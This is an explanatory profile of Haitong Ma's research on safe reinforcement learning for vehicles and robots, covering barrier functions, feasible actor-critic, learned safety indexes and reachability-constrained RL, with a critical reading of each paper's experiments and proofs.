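# Haitong Ma: research on safe reinforcement learning, from Tsinghua to Harvard

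## Training at Tsinghua and first work on safe driving, 2015–2021

Haitong Ma is a reinforcement learning researcher who trained as a vehicle engineer at Tsinghua University in Beijing and began a doctorate at Harvard in 2022. Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts shifts toward actions that earn more of it. A failed attempt does no harm in a video game, but Wei, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy AI*, lists driving with robotics and healthcare as fields where failures can do physical harm. Ma's early papers are about training controllers that keep to a safety limit all the time rather than most of the time. On a homepage from 2022, Ma described much of this research as "learning zero-violation safe policy".

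Ma earned a bachelor's degree in vehicle engineering at Tsinghua in 2019, with a second major in business administration, and a master's in vehicle engineering there in 2022. Sifa Zheng advised Ma for both degrees, and Shengbo Eben Li co-advised the master's. Ma's 2022 CV lists August 2015 as the start of both degrees, but the date for the master's appears to be a mistake, since the bachelor's ran until July 2019.

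Li's group, the Intelligent Driving Laboratory (iDLab), works on control and AI algorithms for automated cars, connected vehicles and driver assistance. Reinforcement learning is one of its four research areas. Li also teaches a graduate course on reinforcement learning and control, and Ma was its teaching assistant in spring 2021. Jianyu Chen, who leads a robotics lab at Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, was a close collaborator, not an adviser, and co-wrote most of Ma's first-author papers from these years. The papers reflect this mix of influences, borrowing at least as much from control theory as from machine learning.

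### Putting a price on danger

The usual mathematical model for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in some state (for a car, the positions and speeds of itself and its neighbours) and takes an action, such as steering or braking. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and is usually a neural network. The aim of training is to find the policy π with the highest expected return R(π), where the return is the sum of rewards over an episode, often with later rewards weighted less.

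A constrained Markov decision process adds a second signal, the cost. A designer might charge 1 for every step in which the car touches something and 0 otherwise. If C(π) is the expected total cost, the problem becomes:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where d is the amount of danger the designer will accept. The common way to solve this is the Lagrangian method, which folds the constraint into the objective with a single weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

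L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Training alternates between adjusting the policy to raise L and changing λ by a small multiple of C(π) − d, without letting λ drop below zero. While the policy is too dangerous, λ rises and the penalty for danger grows. Once the policy is inside the limit, λ falls. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess a fixed penalty, which would make the car reckless if it were too small and keep it from moving if it were too large.

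The scheme has two weaknesses for driving. First, C(π) is an average, so a policy can satisfy the limit and still crash every time it starts from some rare position. Ma worked on that problem later in 2021 with a method called feasible actor-critic. Second, the agent has to take dangerous actions to learn that they are dangerous. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021) mainly criticized model-free methods, which cannot predict what an action will lead to, for this weakness in *Model-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Control Barrier Function*, a paper for the robotics conference IROS.

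### Safe now, and already lost

A state constraint, h(s) ≤ 0, is an alternative to averaging and must hold at every moment. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, h can be the negative of the gap in metres, so it rises above zero if the car hits the obstacle.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at no more than 5 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. If it is 30 m from the obstacle, h is −30 and the constraint holds by a wide margin, but a crash is unavoidable. Even under full braking, the car reaches the obstacle two seconds later at 10 m/s. The state is infeasible, meaning that no policy can keep the constraint from there on, whereas a gap of 40 m or more at the same speed is feasible. A cost signal that registers only collisions stays at zero for those two seconds, so it arrives well after the last chance to prevent the crash.

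Control theory has an older tool for acting earlier, the control barrier function. It limits how fast the state may approach the boundary as well as forbidding the crossing:

h(sₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − α) h(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at step t and α is a number between 0 and 1. Since h is negative in safe states, the condition means that the margin may shrink by at most a fraction α per step. With α = 0.1, the car may use up at most a tenth of its remaining margin each step, and with α = 1, the condition reduces to the plain constraint. If every safe state has an action that satisfies the condition, and the controller always takes such an action, the car never leaves the safe set.

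This version fails for braking. With time steps of 0.1 s, a car moving at 20 m/s will be 2 m closer after one step whether or not the driver brakes, because braking changes the speed in the first step and the position only in the next. The one-step condition therefore holds or fails regardless of the action. Changing the policy's parameters has no effect on the constraint, so a learning algorithm has nothing to learn from. Engineers call the length of this delay the relative degree, m, which is two for distance and braking.

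Ma's answer was to compare states that are m steps apart:

h(sₜ₊ₘ) ≤ (1 − α)ᵐ h(sₜ)

The idea first appeared in *Feasibility Enhancement of Constrained Receding Horizon Control Using Generalized Control Barrier Function* (2021), which Ma wrote with Li, Zheng, Yao Lyu and Xiangteng Zhang, an undergraduate whom Ma was mentoring. That paper dealt with controllers that repeatedly optimise over a short period ahead, a problem that often has no solution once state constraints are added. The IROS paper applied the condition to reinforcement learning. It also proved that m is the minimum number of steps an algorithm of this kind needs to predict, because with fewer, the gradient of the constraint with respect to the policy is exactly zero.

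How well the condition works depends on the choice of α, as the braking car shows. With α = 0.3, which Ma and colleagues used in some of their runs, a car 30 m from the obstacle must still be at least 0.7² × 30 = 14.7 m away two steps later. Under full braking it will be about 26 m away. The condition therefore holds easily even though a crash is already certain, and it first fails roughly 5 m from the obstacle. With α = 0.025, braking can satisfy the condition until the car stops, but at 20 m/s the condition requires a gap of 80 m, twice the stopping distance. *Robot Safe Planning In Dynamic Environments Based On Model Predictive Control* (2024) makes a similar point about generalised barrier functions, which make the controller's optimisation easier to solve but still leave a trade-off between feasibility and safety.

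### The IROS experiment

The algorithm needs a model to train with this condition. Ma and colleagues used a standard simplified model of the car's dynamics and assumed that every other vehicle keeps its speed and either goes straight or turns at a constant rate. At each update, the algorithm predicts m steps ahead and estimates how small changes to the policy would affect the return and the constraint. It then solves a small optimisation problem to find the change that improves the return most without breaking the barrier condition or moving the policy too far at once. Sometimes no such change exists, and the algorithm takes a recovery step instead. A strict α makes this happen more often, so a second version of the method adapts α, loosening the condition whenever the predicted violation exceeds a tolerance.

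The test was a simulated intersection 50 m across, with six-lane roads and random traffic. The car had to follow a set path while monitoring up to eight other vehicles. Each algorithm got 2 million interactions with the simulator. The baselines were constrained policy optimization, a widely used model-free method, and a model-based method that applies the plain constraint to each of ten predicted steps. The barrier versions needed three predicted steps.

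| Algorithm | Average violation per episode | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function, adaptive α | 0.169 | −1.052 |
| Barrier function, fixed α | 0.374 | −0.769 |
| Model-based, plain constraint | 0.493 | −0.785 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 0.646 | −0.735 |

Violation here measures how far the car intrudes on the safety distance around other vehicles, not how often it collides. Ma and colleagues report reductions of 24.14% to 73.83%, but the two figures have different baselines. The smaller compares the fixed-α version with the plain model-based method, and the larger compares the adaptive version with constrained policy optimization, the weakest entry in the table. The adaptive version still reduces violation by about 66% compared with the plain model-based method.

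The adaptive version, however, had the worst return, with a penalty for poor tracking about 43% larger than that of constrained policy optimization. It is also hard to know how much of the gain came from the adaptation, because the adaptive version started with α at 0.1 while the fixed one stayed at 0.3. The stricter starting point could account for some of the gain.

The speed result seems easier to explain. On average, the plain model-based method needed 3.36 times as many interactions as the two barrier versions to reach the same levels of return. That is close to the ratio of ten predicted steps to three, about what one would expect if shorter predictions were the reason.

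The team then put a trained policy in a real car, a Chang-An CS55, at a two-lane intersection. A simulator generated the other traffic and fed the vehicles' positions to the controller. In nine test cases, three for each direction of travel, the car avoided the virtual vehicles by slowing, stopping, speeding up or steering around them. The tests showed that the policy could run on real hardware with a real vehicle's dynamics. They gave little evidence of how the method copes with human drivers, who do not hold their speed and turning rate constant, a limitation Ma and colleagues acknowledged. The method reduced violations substantially but did not eliminate them, which they attributed to the approximations in solving each update.

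### The laboratory's driving systems

Ma was first author of both barrier-function papers. Ma played a supporting part in the laboratory's larger driving systems, for which Yang Guan and Yangang Ren shared first authorship. The more fully documented of these is the framework for automated vehicles that Guan, Ren and colleagues proposed in *Integrated Decision and Control* (2021). Ma was fifth of the paper's eight authors. Ma's IROS controller ran inside this framework when it drove the real car.

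The framework addresses a trade-off between speed and explainability in automated driving. Conventional systems pass information through separate modules for prediction, planning and control, which is slow in dense traffic. A single neural network that goes straight from perception to steering is fast, but engineers struggle to explain what it does. Integrated Decision and Control splits the job into two layers. The upper layer draws a few candidate paths through the intersection using only fixed information, such as the road layout. The lower layer then handles everything that moves, using two neural networks. One estimates the penalty for following each path in the current traffic, and the car picks the path with the lowest penalty. The other, the policy, produces the steering and acceleration. All the computationally intensive optimisation happens beforehand, in training.

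That training penalizes the squared size of each safety violation predicted over 2.5 seconds. The penalty's weight starts at 1 and grows by 10% every 10,000 iterations. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, it grows whether or not the policy is breaking the constraints. Guan and colleagues proved that the procedure converges to the optimal policy under certain assumptions, but stated that the trained policy has no strict safety guarantee. Training checks only a sample of states, and a real network cannot fit the ideal policy exactly.

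They therefore added a safety shield that checks five steps, or half a second, ahead. If the policy's action would lead to a collision within that time, the shield substitutes the nearest action that would not. A car at 20 m/s covers at most 10 m in half a second, so the shield would not change the action of the car 30 m from its obstacle, even though that car can no longer avoid a collision. The policy still has to avoid such infeasible states by itself.

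In simulation, the system chose an action within 10 ms. A conventional solver working on the same problem during the drive took about 1,000 ms and produced the same path and similar controls. Guan and colleagues also compared the system with two alternatives in 100 simulated crossings. Their system had no collisions and took 7.86 seconds on average to cross. A rule-based planner also had no collisions but took 24.4 seconds, and 13 times it needed more than a second to reach a decision. A model-free agent, which learned from a reward of 100 for crossing safely and −100 for a collision, was quickest at 6.73 seconds but had 31 collisions and 17 red-light violations.

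The advantage over the rule-based planner is in speed, since neither had a collision. 100 runs without a collision are not very strong evidence of safety, because the true collision rate could still be as high as about 3%. The model-free agent was also a fairly weak baseline, because it had no explicit safety constraint.

Road tests followed at a real intersection, again with simulated traffic and signals, this time because of legal requirements. The car completed nine runs, three for each direction, and made every decision within 15 ms. In a separate test, a person twice pulled the steering wheel off course during a left turn, and the controller corrected the heading and finished the turn.

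Ma was third of seven authors on the companion paper, *Learn collision-free self-driving skills at urban intersections with model-based reinforcement learning* (2021), which Guan and Ren also led. The team trained a safe reinforcement learning controller for intersections, again using a predictive model, and ran it on a real automated vehicle. The paper won the best student paper award (second place, according to the certificate) at ITSC 2021, the IEEE's intelligent transportation conference. Ma's CV gives the ranking as 2 out of 597.

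## Safety for every starting state, 2021–2022

Ma's main objection to the usual constrained Markov decision process is that it limits only the average cost across starting states. Suppose a robot has two equally likely starting states, and its designer limits the expected total cost to 10. A policy with a cost of 2 from the first state and 18 from the second averages 10, so it meets the limit but is unsafe from the second state. In *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), Ma, Guan and colleagues added that one also can't tell from the average which states are unsafe.

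They demonstrated the problem on emergency braking, where a formula gives the exact set of states from which a car can stop in time. They trained a policy with a limit on the average, using only starting states from which stopping was possible, then ran it from a grid of 10,000 starting states. The states from which it avoided a collision poorly matched the set given by the formula.

Demanding safety from every state would go too far, because some states are infeasible. Ma and colleagues instead asked for statewise safety, which means that the policy must meet the limit from each starting state where at least one policy could. If v_C(s) is the expected total cost from state s, with later costs weighted less, the requirement is:

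v_C(s) ≤ d for every feasible starting state s

The policy in the example fails this test if any other policy could bring the second state's cost down to 10.

### A multiplier for every state

The Lagrangian method puts one multiplier on one constraint. Statewise safety needs a constraint for each of infinitely many states, and the designer doesn't know beforehand which states are feasible. Feasible actor-critic (FAC) deals with this by training a neural network that takes in a state and outputs a multiplier λ(s) for it. The objective becomes:

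L(π, λ) = E[v(s) − λ(s)(v_C(s) − d)]

Here v(s) is the expected return from state s, and E is an average over sampled states. This average is much less of a problem than the old one because each state has its own multiplier, so extra safety in one state cannot offset danger in another.

During training, the agent acts and stores what happened at each step. FAC uses this record to learn Q-functions, which estimate the total future reward after taking a given action in a given state, and a similar function for future cost. It then alternates between updating the policy and updating λ(s). The policy update favors actions with high estimated reward and low estimated cost, with the cost weighted by λ(s). The other update adjusts each λ(s) as in the ordinary Lagrangian method, but uses only the estimated cost from that state.

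In the example, the first state's cost is 8 under the limit, so its multiplier falls to zero. The second state's cost is 8 over, so its multiplier rises, increasing the penalty for unsafe behavior there. If the policy gets that cost down to 10, the multiplier settles at a finite value. But if no policy can get it below 14, the excess is always at least 4 and the multiplier grows without bound.

The multiplier can therefore show where a state lies. Zero means the state is inside the feasible region, a finite positive value means it is on the boundary, and unbounded growth means it is infeasible. In infeasible states, the cost term eventually outweighs the reward, so the policy there becomes as safe as it can be.

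An estimated cost above the limit could mean that no policy can be safe from that state or just that the current policy needs more training. Ma and colleagues wanted to use the multiplier to distinguish the two cases.

How well it does so is less clear. The interpretation assumes strong duality, meaning that optimising the policy and the multipliers in either order gives the same answer. Ma and colleagues assumed this for simplicity and acknowledged that it may fail in complex environments. A real network also never outputs infinity, so they set a threshold of 2 by hand, based on the relative sizes of the gradients of return and cost.

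Their evidence was one selected episode from each of two tasks. In one episode, λ rose above 2 while moving blocks were in the robot's way. The robot turned and waited. λ fell when the blocks moved away and reached zero as the robot headed unobstructed to its destination. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the network classifies a state correctly.

### Fewer dangerous episodes, lower returns

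Ma and colleagues compared FAC with three methods that limit the average cost. The first, constrained policy optimization (CPO), was the model-free baseline in the IROS paper. The other two, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, each add a single multiplier to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The easier tests gave three simulated walking robots a speed limit of 1.5. FAC's average speed was below the limit on all three, and it had the highest average return on each. On one robot it barely beat CPO, 1,318 to 1,303. On another its return was 1,651, while the closest competitor got 1,483 and broke the limit with an average speed of 1.67. Some of this advantage may come from soft actor-critic, the algorithm FAC extends, rather than from the multiplier network. Soft actor-critic reuses old experience, whereas the baselines learn only from fresh data.

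The harder tests used Safety Gym, OpenAI's benchmark of simulated robots that must complete tasks among obstacles. No more than 10% of steps were supposed to be dangerous. Costs were discounted by 1% per step, so this meant a limit of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 on the discounted total. An episode counted as dangerous if more than 10% of its steps were.

| Task and measure | FAC | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
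|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button: dangerous episodes in 100 | 3 | 73 | 52 | 66 |
| Point-Button: dangerous steps | 6.4% | 13.2% | 10.5% | 11.1% |
| Point-Button: return | 17.08 | 25.67 | 18.76 | 20.48 |
| Car-Goal: dangerous episodes in 100 | 8 | 77 | 69 | 47 |
| Car-Goal: dangerous steps | 6.1% | 16.7% | 12.3% | 9.8% |
| Car-Goal: return | 7.51 | 18.62 | 12.49 | 10.99 |

PPO-Lagrangian's result on Car-Goal best illustrates Ma's objection. Its average of 9.8% met the limit, yet 47 of its 100 test episodes were dangerous. Ma and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted the estimated costs of individual states during training on Point-Button. With TRPO-Lagrangian, the costs were spread roughly evenly around the limit, so about half of the states exceeded it, while with FAC most states were under it.

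The comparison somewhat favors FAC. Its average rate of dangerous steps was also far below 10%, and any method that was more cautious overall would probably achieve some of the same drop in dangerous episodes. A fairer test would give the baselines a stricter limit, perhaps 6%, and count their dangerous episodes again. CPO is a particularly weak baseline because it exceeded even the average limit on both tasks.

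FAC also had lower returns. On Point-Button, its return was 9% below TRPO-Lagrangian's and 33% below CPO's. On Car-Goal, it was 32% below PPO-Lagrangian's and 60% below CPO's.

These losses are surprising given one of the paper's theorems, according to which FAC's best possible return is at least as high as that of the average-based method. The theorem assumes that return is concave, and cost convex, in both the state and the policy. Ma and colleagues conceded that this "may be a little strong", but the theorem seems to have a bigger problem. Another theorem in the paper establishes that, when all starting states are feasible, any policy that meets the limit from each state also meets it on average. The average-based method then has more policies to choose from, so its best return cannot be lower than FAC's, and the two theorems are compatible only if the best returns are equal.

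The proof also uses a lemma that minimising a convex function of two variables over one of them leaves a concave function of the other. This is false, because minimising x² + y² over y leaves x², which is convex.

Alternating updates to the policy and the multiplier network tend to make the policy oscillate between too cautious and too reckless. To reduce this, Ma and colleagues updated the multiplier network less often than the policy and started training it only when costs were already near the limit. They still listed oscillation and sensitivity to how the multiplier network is updated as unsolved problems.

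For a car, though, the limit itself is the larger problem. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, so an episode with 100 dangerous steps would count as safe.

### A warning before the collision

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) explained in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* why setting the cost limit to zero doesn't fix the problem. Penalties come only from danger the agent has experienced, so an agent that became perfectly safe would stop receiving them and gradually forget what is dangerous, unless it had a signal that didn't depend on accidents.

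Ma found such a signal by working with Changliu Liu, who leads the Intelligent Control Lab at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. Ma interned remotely with Liu in the summer of 2021. Liu had been developing safe control methods based on energy functions since at least 2014, when Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka published a method built around a "safety index".

A safety index φ(s) is a number that is low in safe states and high in dangerous ones. It is one kind of safety certificate, a function of the state that proves safety if some action can always keep it low or bring it down. If s′ is the next state, the action must satisfy:

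φ(s′) < max{φ(s) − η, 0}

The number η sets how fast the index has to fall. With η = 0.1, an agent in a state where φ is 0.5 must bring φ below 0.4 on the next step. If φ is −0.3, the agent can take any action that keeps φ below zero. The control barrier functions in Ma's earlier work are stricter here, since they restrict the agent even when it is far from danger.

Ma and Liu used an index for obstacle avoidance of this form:

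φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − kḋ

In this formula, d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min is the smallest safe distance, and ḋ is the rate at which d changes, which is negative when the robot is approaching. The designer chooses σ, n and k.

With σ = 0.04, n = 2, k = 1 and a minimum distance of 0.3 m, a robot 1 m from the obstacle and approaching at 0.5 m/s has an index φ of 0.04 + 0.09 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.37. At 1 m/s the index is 0.13, so the robot must act, although it is still 0.7 m outside the minimum distance. If the robot is 0.95 m away one step later and has kept its speed, φ has risen to about 0.23 and the condition fails. If it has braked to 0.8 m/s by that point, φ has dropped to about 0.03, which satisfies the condition with η = 0.

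Because the formula includes speed, braking changes the index within one step. The agent therefore doesn't need the multi-step model predictions that Ma's barrier-function method required, as long as it can measure its speed relative to the obstacle.

Ma, Liu and colleagues built the safe set actor-critic (SSAC) algorithm on this idea. It keeps FAC's multiplier network but replaces the limit on future cost with the condition on φ. The agent learns from experience how each action changes φ, so it can recognise a dangerous action before taking it.

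The designer still has to supply an index that works. SSAC used the values in the example above, which satisfy a design rule from *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2022). Unlike SSAC, which needs no model, the method in that paper has to query a model of the robot while it runs, though the model can be a black box.

The team tested SSAC on four Safety Gym set-ups with five random seeds each. The trained policies had no violations but earned less reward than the baselines. In the most realistic test, a real vehicle controller ran a policy for driving through a simulated intersection, but about 0.5% of steps still incurred a cost. The team attributed this to the simulator, which may be right.

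"Zero violation" also applies only to the finished policy. Early in training, the agent hasn't yet learned how its actions affect the index, so it breaks the constraint. That is acceptable in a simulator but not for a robot learning on a real road. *State-wise Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, from Liu's group, the Intelligent Control Lab, describes a later method, S-3PO, that uses a safety monitor to prevent violations during training as well.

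### Learning the index and the policy together

How well SSAC works depends on the index it starts with. An index is valid if every state has at least one action that satisfies the condition, and finding a valid one by hand is very hard for a complicated robot. Earlier methods could learn an index given a known controller, or learn a controller given a valid index. In *Joint Synthesis of Safe Control Policies and Safety Certificates*, slides for an October 2021 workshop, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) asked what to do when neither exists.

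Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) presented feasible actor-critic with safety index synthesis (FAC-SIS) in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*. FAC-SIS learns the safety index parameters σ, n and k, adjusting them to reduce the violations that remain under the best available policy.

Once the policy and multipliers have settled, the penalty is zero in any state where some action satisfies the condition. Where no action does, the multiplier rises to a cap, λ_max. The total penalty is then λ_max times the average unavoidable violation, which a better index should reduce, so the same objective can train the policy, the multipliers and the index.

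FAC-SIS updates the policy every 3 training steps, the multipliers every 12 and the index every 24, so that each slower part responds to faster parts that have had time to adapt. Ma and colleagues proved that this process converges to a local optimum under certain assumptions about the learning rates and networks. But a locally optimal index could still have states where no action satisfies the safety constraint.

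Another potential weakness is that the objective rewards an index for being easy to satisfy, which is different from being protective. According to the paper's derivation, lowering σ reduces violations whenever the index is below zero. If σ fell far enough below zero, the index would classify a collision as safe. This didn't happen in the experiments, where σ ended at about 0.096, but nothing in the objective obviously rules it out.

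The main experiments used six Safety Gym environments and five random seeds. The robot had to reach a goal or push an object to one, among obstacles of different types and sizes. The baselines were CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, now with their cost limits set to zero, plus two versions of FAC with fixed indexes. One index used distance alone, and the other was a handcrafted formula that included speed.

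FAC-SIS was the only method whose trained policies had zero violations in every environment. The three average-based methods had violations in all of them, as expected from the argument about vanishing penalties. The distance-only index had the worst safety record, and the handcrafted index failed in environments with larger obstacles. FAC-SIS earned about as much reward as the other methods on the Push task but less on the Goal tasks.

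Ma and colleagues also tested the indexes themselves in a smaller experiment, simulating 100 trajectories in a simple environment with one obstacle. A trajectory failed if the robot hit the obstacle or reached a state where no action satisfied the condition.

| Index | k | σ | n | Successful trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Handcrafted | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 70% |
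| Learned by FAC-SIS | 0.782 | 0.096 | 1.149 | 99% |
| Known valid index | 1 | 0.04 | 2 | 100% |

SSAC used the known valid index, which did slightly better than the learned index, so FAC-SIS is mainly useful where no design rule is available. None of the handcrafted index's 30 failures was a collision. In each, the robot reached a state where the condition had become impossible to satisfy. The learned index mostly eliminated such states.

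The paper appeared as an oral presentation at the 2022 Learning for Dynamics and Control Conference (L4DC) and was one of three finalists for the best paper award (3 out of 176, according to Ma's CV).

Ma and colleagues also checked how many of the safe states the learned index covers. For the simple environment, they used a numerical method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis to compute the largest set of states from which a robot can avoid the obstacle indefinitely. They then compared this set with the learned index's safe set at three robot headings. The handcrafted index had wrongly classed some states as safe when the robot could not avoid the obstacle indefinitely from them. The learned index excluded these states, but it also excluded some from which the robot could have stayed safe.

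They gave two reasons for the shortfall. A formula with three adjustable numbers can take only a limited range of shapes, and the training also optimizes for reward, which may shrink the safe set. They suggested that future work replace the formula with something more flexible, such as a neural network.

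## Reachability constraints with Dongjie Yu, 2022, and their later use

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis had shown which safe states Ma and Liu's learned index missed. Ma next worked with Dongjie Yu of Tsinghua's School of Vehicle and Mobility to learn the largest feasible set directly with a neural network. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) presented the method, RCRL, in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* at the machine learning conference ICML. Yu and Ma contributed equally, and Ma did the work while still at Tsinghua.

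Reachability analysis finds the states from which a system will end up in a forbidden state no matter how well it is controlled. The classical method solves an equation on a grid that covers every combination of the state variables, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit at about six variables. With 100 grid points per variable, six variables already require a trillion points. In 2019, Jaime Fisac and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning could approximate the solution from experience instead, but their agents learned only to be as safe as possible and ignored reward.

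Yu and Ma rejected summed costs because a sum spreads the danger of one moment over the whole trip, although a crash takes only a single time step. They also rejected hand-designed certificates, which tend to exclude feasible states.

### The worst moment ahead

RCRL scores a state by the worst violation that will follow it. If a policy takes the agent from s₀ = s through s₁, s₂ and so on, the safety value of s is:

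V_h(s) = max over t of h(sₜ)

If V_h(s) is zero or less, h never rises above zero, so s is in that policy's feasible set. The largest feasible set contains every state from which at least one policy keeps h at or below zero.

For the braking car, h is the negative of the gap. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial from Shengbo Eben Li's group, give a formula for a car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v:

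V_h = −gap + v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 20 m/s with full braking of 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. A gap of 50 m gives a value of −10, because the car stops with 10 m to spare. A gap of 30 m gives +10, because the gap is 10 m too short for the car to stop in time.

The value also depends on the policy. Suppose the gap is 45 m and the policy brakes at only 4 m/s². The car then needs 50 m to stop, so V_h is +5, whereas full braking would give −5. The state is feasible but lies outside this policy's feasible set, and more training could bring it inside.

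To learn V_h from single steps, the agent needs an equation that links neighbouring states. The largest number in a series is either the first number or the largest of the rest. Here the first number is h(s), and the rest is the series that begins at the next state, s′. So:

V_h(s) = max{h(s), V_h(s′)}

As the car brakes from 50 m away, h rises from −50 to −10, but every state on the way has a safety value of −10, the value of h where the car stops.

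The equation also has false solutions. If h never exceeds 100 and the network outputs 100 for every state, both sides equal 100 and nothing corrects the mistake. Yu and Ma therefore used a discounted version from Fisac's group, with γ slightly below 1:

V_h(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), V_h(s′)}

The first term ties each estimate to a value of h the agent has observed. Each full update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so there is only one solution.

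Ganai and colleagues point out that this solution is not quite the true safety value. Any error makes it too low, which is the unsafe direction, because it mixes in h(s), which is never above the true maximum. With the RCRL paper's discount factor, γ = 0.99, and steps of 0.1 s, the value for a car braking from 20 m/s is about 5 m too low, so a 36 m gap would count as safe when the car needs 40 m. Raising γ to 0.999 cuts the error to about half a metre, but learning converges more slowly.

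### Reward where safety is possible

Under RCRL's objective, a policy starting from a feasible state should earn the highest return it can while keeping V_h at or below zero. From an infeasible state, it should ignore the return and make V_h as low as possible.

At 50 m, the car can keep its speed for another half second before it has to brake fully, whereas a policy that only minimised V_h would brake at once. At 30 m, it should brake as hard as it can.

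The designer doesn't know in advance which states are feasible, so Yu and colleagues reused the multiplier network from feasible actor-critic. With v(s) again the expected return, the training objective is:

L(π, λ) = E[−v(s) + λ(s)V_h(s)]

Training adjusts the policy to lower L and the multipliers to raise it. As in FAC-SIS, the multipliers of infeasible states rise to a preset cap. Yu and Ma proved that the solution approaches that of the two-part problem as the cap goes to infinity. Unlike feasible actor-critic, the method doesn't require the designer to choose a cost limit.

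Their convergence proof, like that of FAC-SIS, relies on different learning speeds. The estimates of return and safety are updated fastest, the policy more slowly and the multipliers slowest. In the drone experiment described below, the three learning rates started at 10⁻⁴, 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 6 × 10⁻⁷.

The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, but the experiments had continuous ones. It also assumes learning-rate schedules that no finite training run can follow exactly. Yu and colleagues acknowledged both gaps.

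The proof also guarantees only a local optimum, which seems to weaken the paper's main theoretical claim that RCRL's solution has the largest feasible set if the starting states cover that set. The claim follows almost immediately from the constraint, which requires the policy to be safe from every feasible starting state. But a policy stuck at a local optimum might stay unsafe in a state where a better policy would be safe. The multiplier there would rise to its cap, as it does in a truly infeasible state.

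### A drone that could not follow its circle

In the first test, a double integrator, the agent controlled the acceleration of a point moving along a line. Position and velocity had to stay between −5 and 5, with acceleration limited to 0.5. This problem is small enough for a numerical solver to compute the largest feasible set. RCRL learned a set that closely matched it, while a predictive controller with a barrier-function constraint had a smaller one.

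Reward and safety conflicted more in the second test. A simulated drone had to follow a circle of radius 1 m centred at a height of 1 m, but could fly only between 0.5 m and 1.5 m, so the top and bottom of the circle were off limits. All the methods extended soft actor-critic, and the results are averages over five runs.

RCRL learned to follow the circle closely where that was allowed and had no violations by the end of training. The baseline that limited average cost and the one that used a fixed penalty for violations both earned more reward by leaving the permitted band. The barrier-function baseline stayed safe but only moved horizontally. The safety-index baseline flew above the upper limit and then moved horizontally.

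Yu and colleagues blamed the last two results on hand-chosen certificates that describe the feasible set badly. The particular choices were also poor. The barrier condition required the rate of change of h plus 0.1h to be at most zero. In the middle of the band h is −0.5, so the drone could climb or descend at no more than 0.05 m/s, far too slow to follow the circle.

The safety index appears to have had a worse problem, because its formula squares h and so loses the sign that distinguishes inside from outside. A drone hovering 0.4 m above the limit has an index of 0.1 − 0.4² = −0.06, which counts as safe. In the obstacle-avoidance formula that Ma and Liu used, the squared quantity was a distance, which cannot be negative. The experiment shows how easily a hand-designed certificate can go wrong, but it provides little evidence of how RCRL compares with a good one.

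The third test used point, car and four-legged robots in Safety Gym, with up to 112 sensor readings, far more variables than a grid can handle. RCRL had the fewest violations, and its returns were similar to or better than those of the barrier-function and safety-index baselines, whose violation rates kept oscillating near zero. No exact solution exists for these tasks, so the team could not check the learned feasible sets as they had for the double integrator.

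All of these results concern trained policies. During training, RCRL explores the edge of the feasible set instead of staying well inside it. The team acknowledged that this causes more violations early on and suggested model-based methods as one way to make learning safer. The theory also assumes deterministic dynamics, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same result.

### Follow-up work

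Ganai, Gao and Herbert addressed random dynamics in a 2023 method called RESPO. When dynamics are random, most states carry some risk of a violation, so requiring safety in the worst case rules out nearly every state. RESPO instead estimates the probability of a violation and uses it to weight the two parts of an objective much like RCRL's.

RESPO also replaces the worst violation with the summed cost, which fixes another weakness. Under V_h, an agent that has broken a constraint badly has no reason to avoid smaller violations afterwards. A drone that has been 1 m outside its band could stay 0.9 m outside forever without raising its worst violation, but its summed cost would keep growing until it returned. Ganai and colleagues list the lack of a guaranteed return to safety among the open problems for reachability methods.

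Yang and colleagues, including Changliu Liu, put RCRL into a wider theory of feasibility. They credit it with extending Fisac's approach to include reward, but criticise the early papers for using terms inconsistently. In feasible actor-critic, for example, a feasible state was one from which the total cost could stay under a limit, while in RCRL it was one from which the agent could avoid violations forever. They also warn that a learned feasible set may lack a strong guarantee, because networks are approximate and training data are limited.

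One of their braking experiments suggests another reason why barrier functions reduce performance. They chose a barrier function identical to the reachability formula, so both gave the largest feasible set. The car still braked earlier under the barrier condition, because that condition limits how fast the margin may shrink, while the reachability constraint requires only that the next state be feasible. This limit may therefore explain some of the caution that Yu and Ma attributed to small feasible sets. The experiment used the exact formula, so it doesn't show how well a network would learn it.

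### Safe Score Matching

In *Safe Score Matching* (September 2026), Li, Kim and Herbert adopted RCRL's two-part problem but argued that RCRL used the wrong kind of policy for it. RCRL's policy draws actions from a distribution with a single peak. If an obstacle is straight ahead, swerving either left or right may be safe while everything in between leads to a crash. A single-peaked policy has to commit to one side or put some probability on actions that crash.

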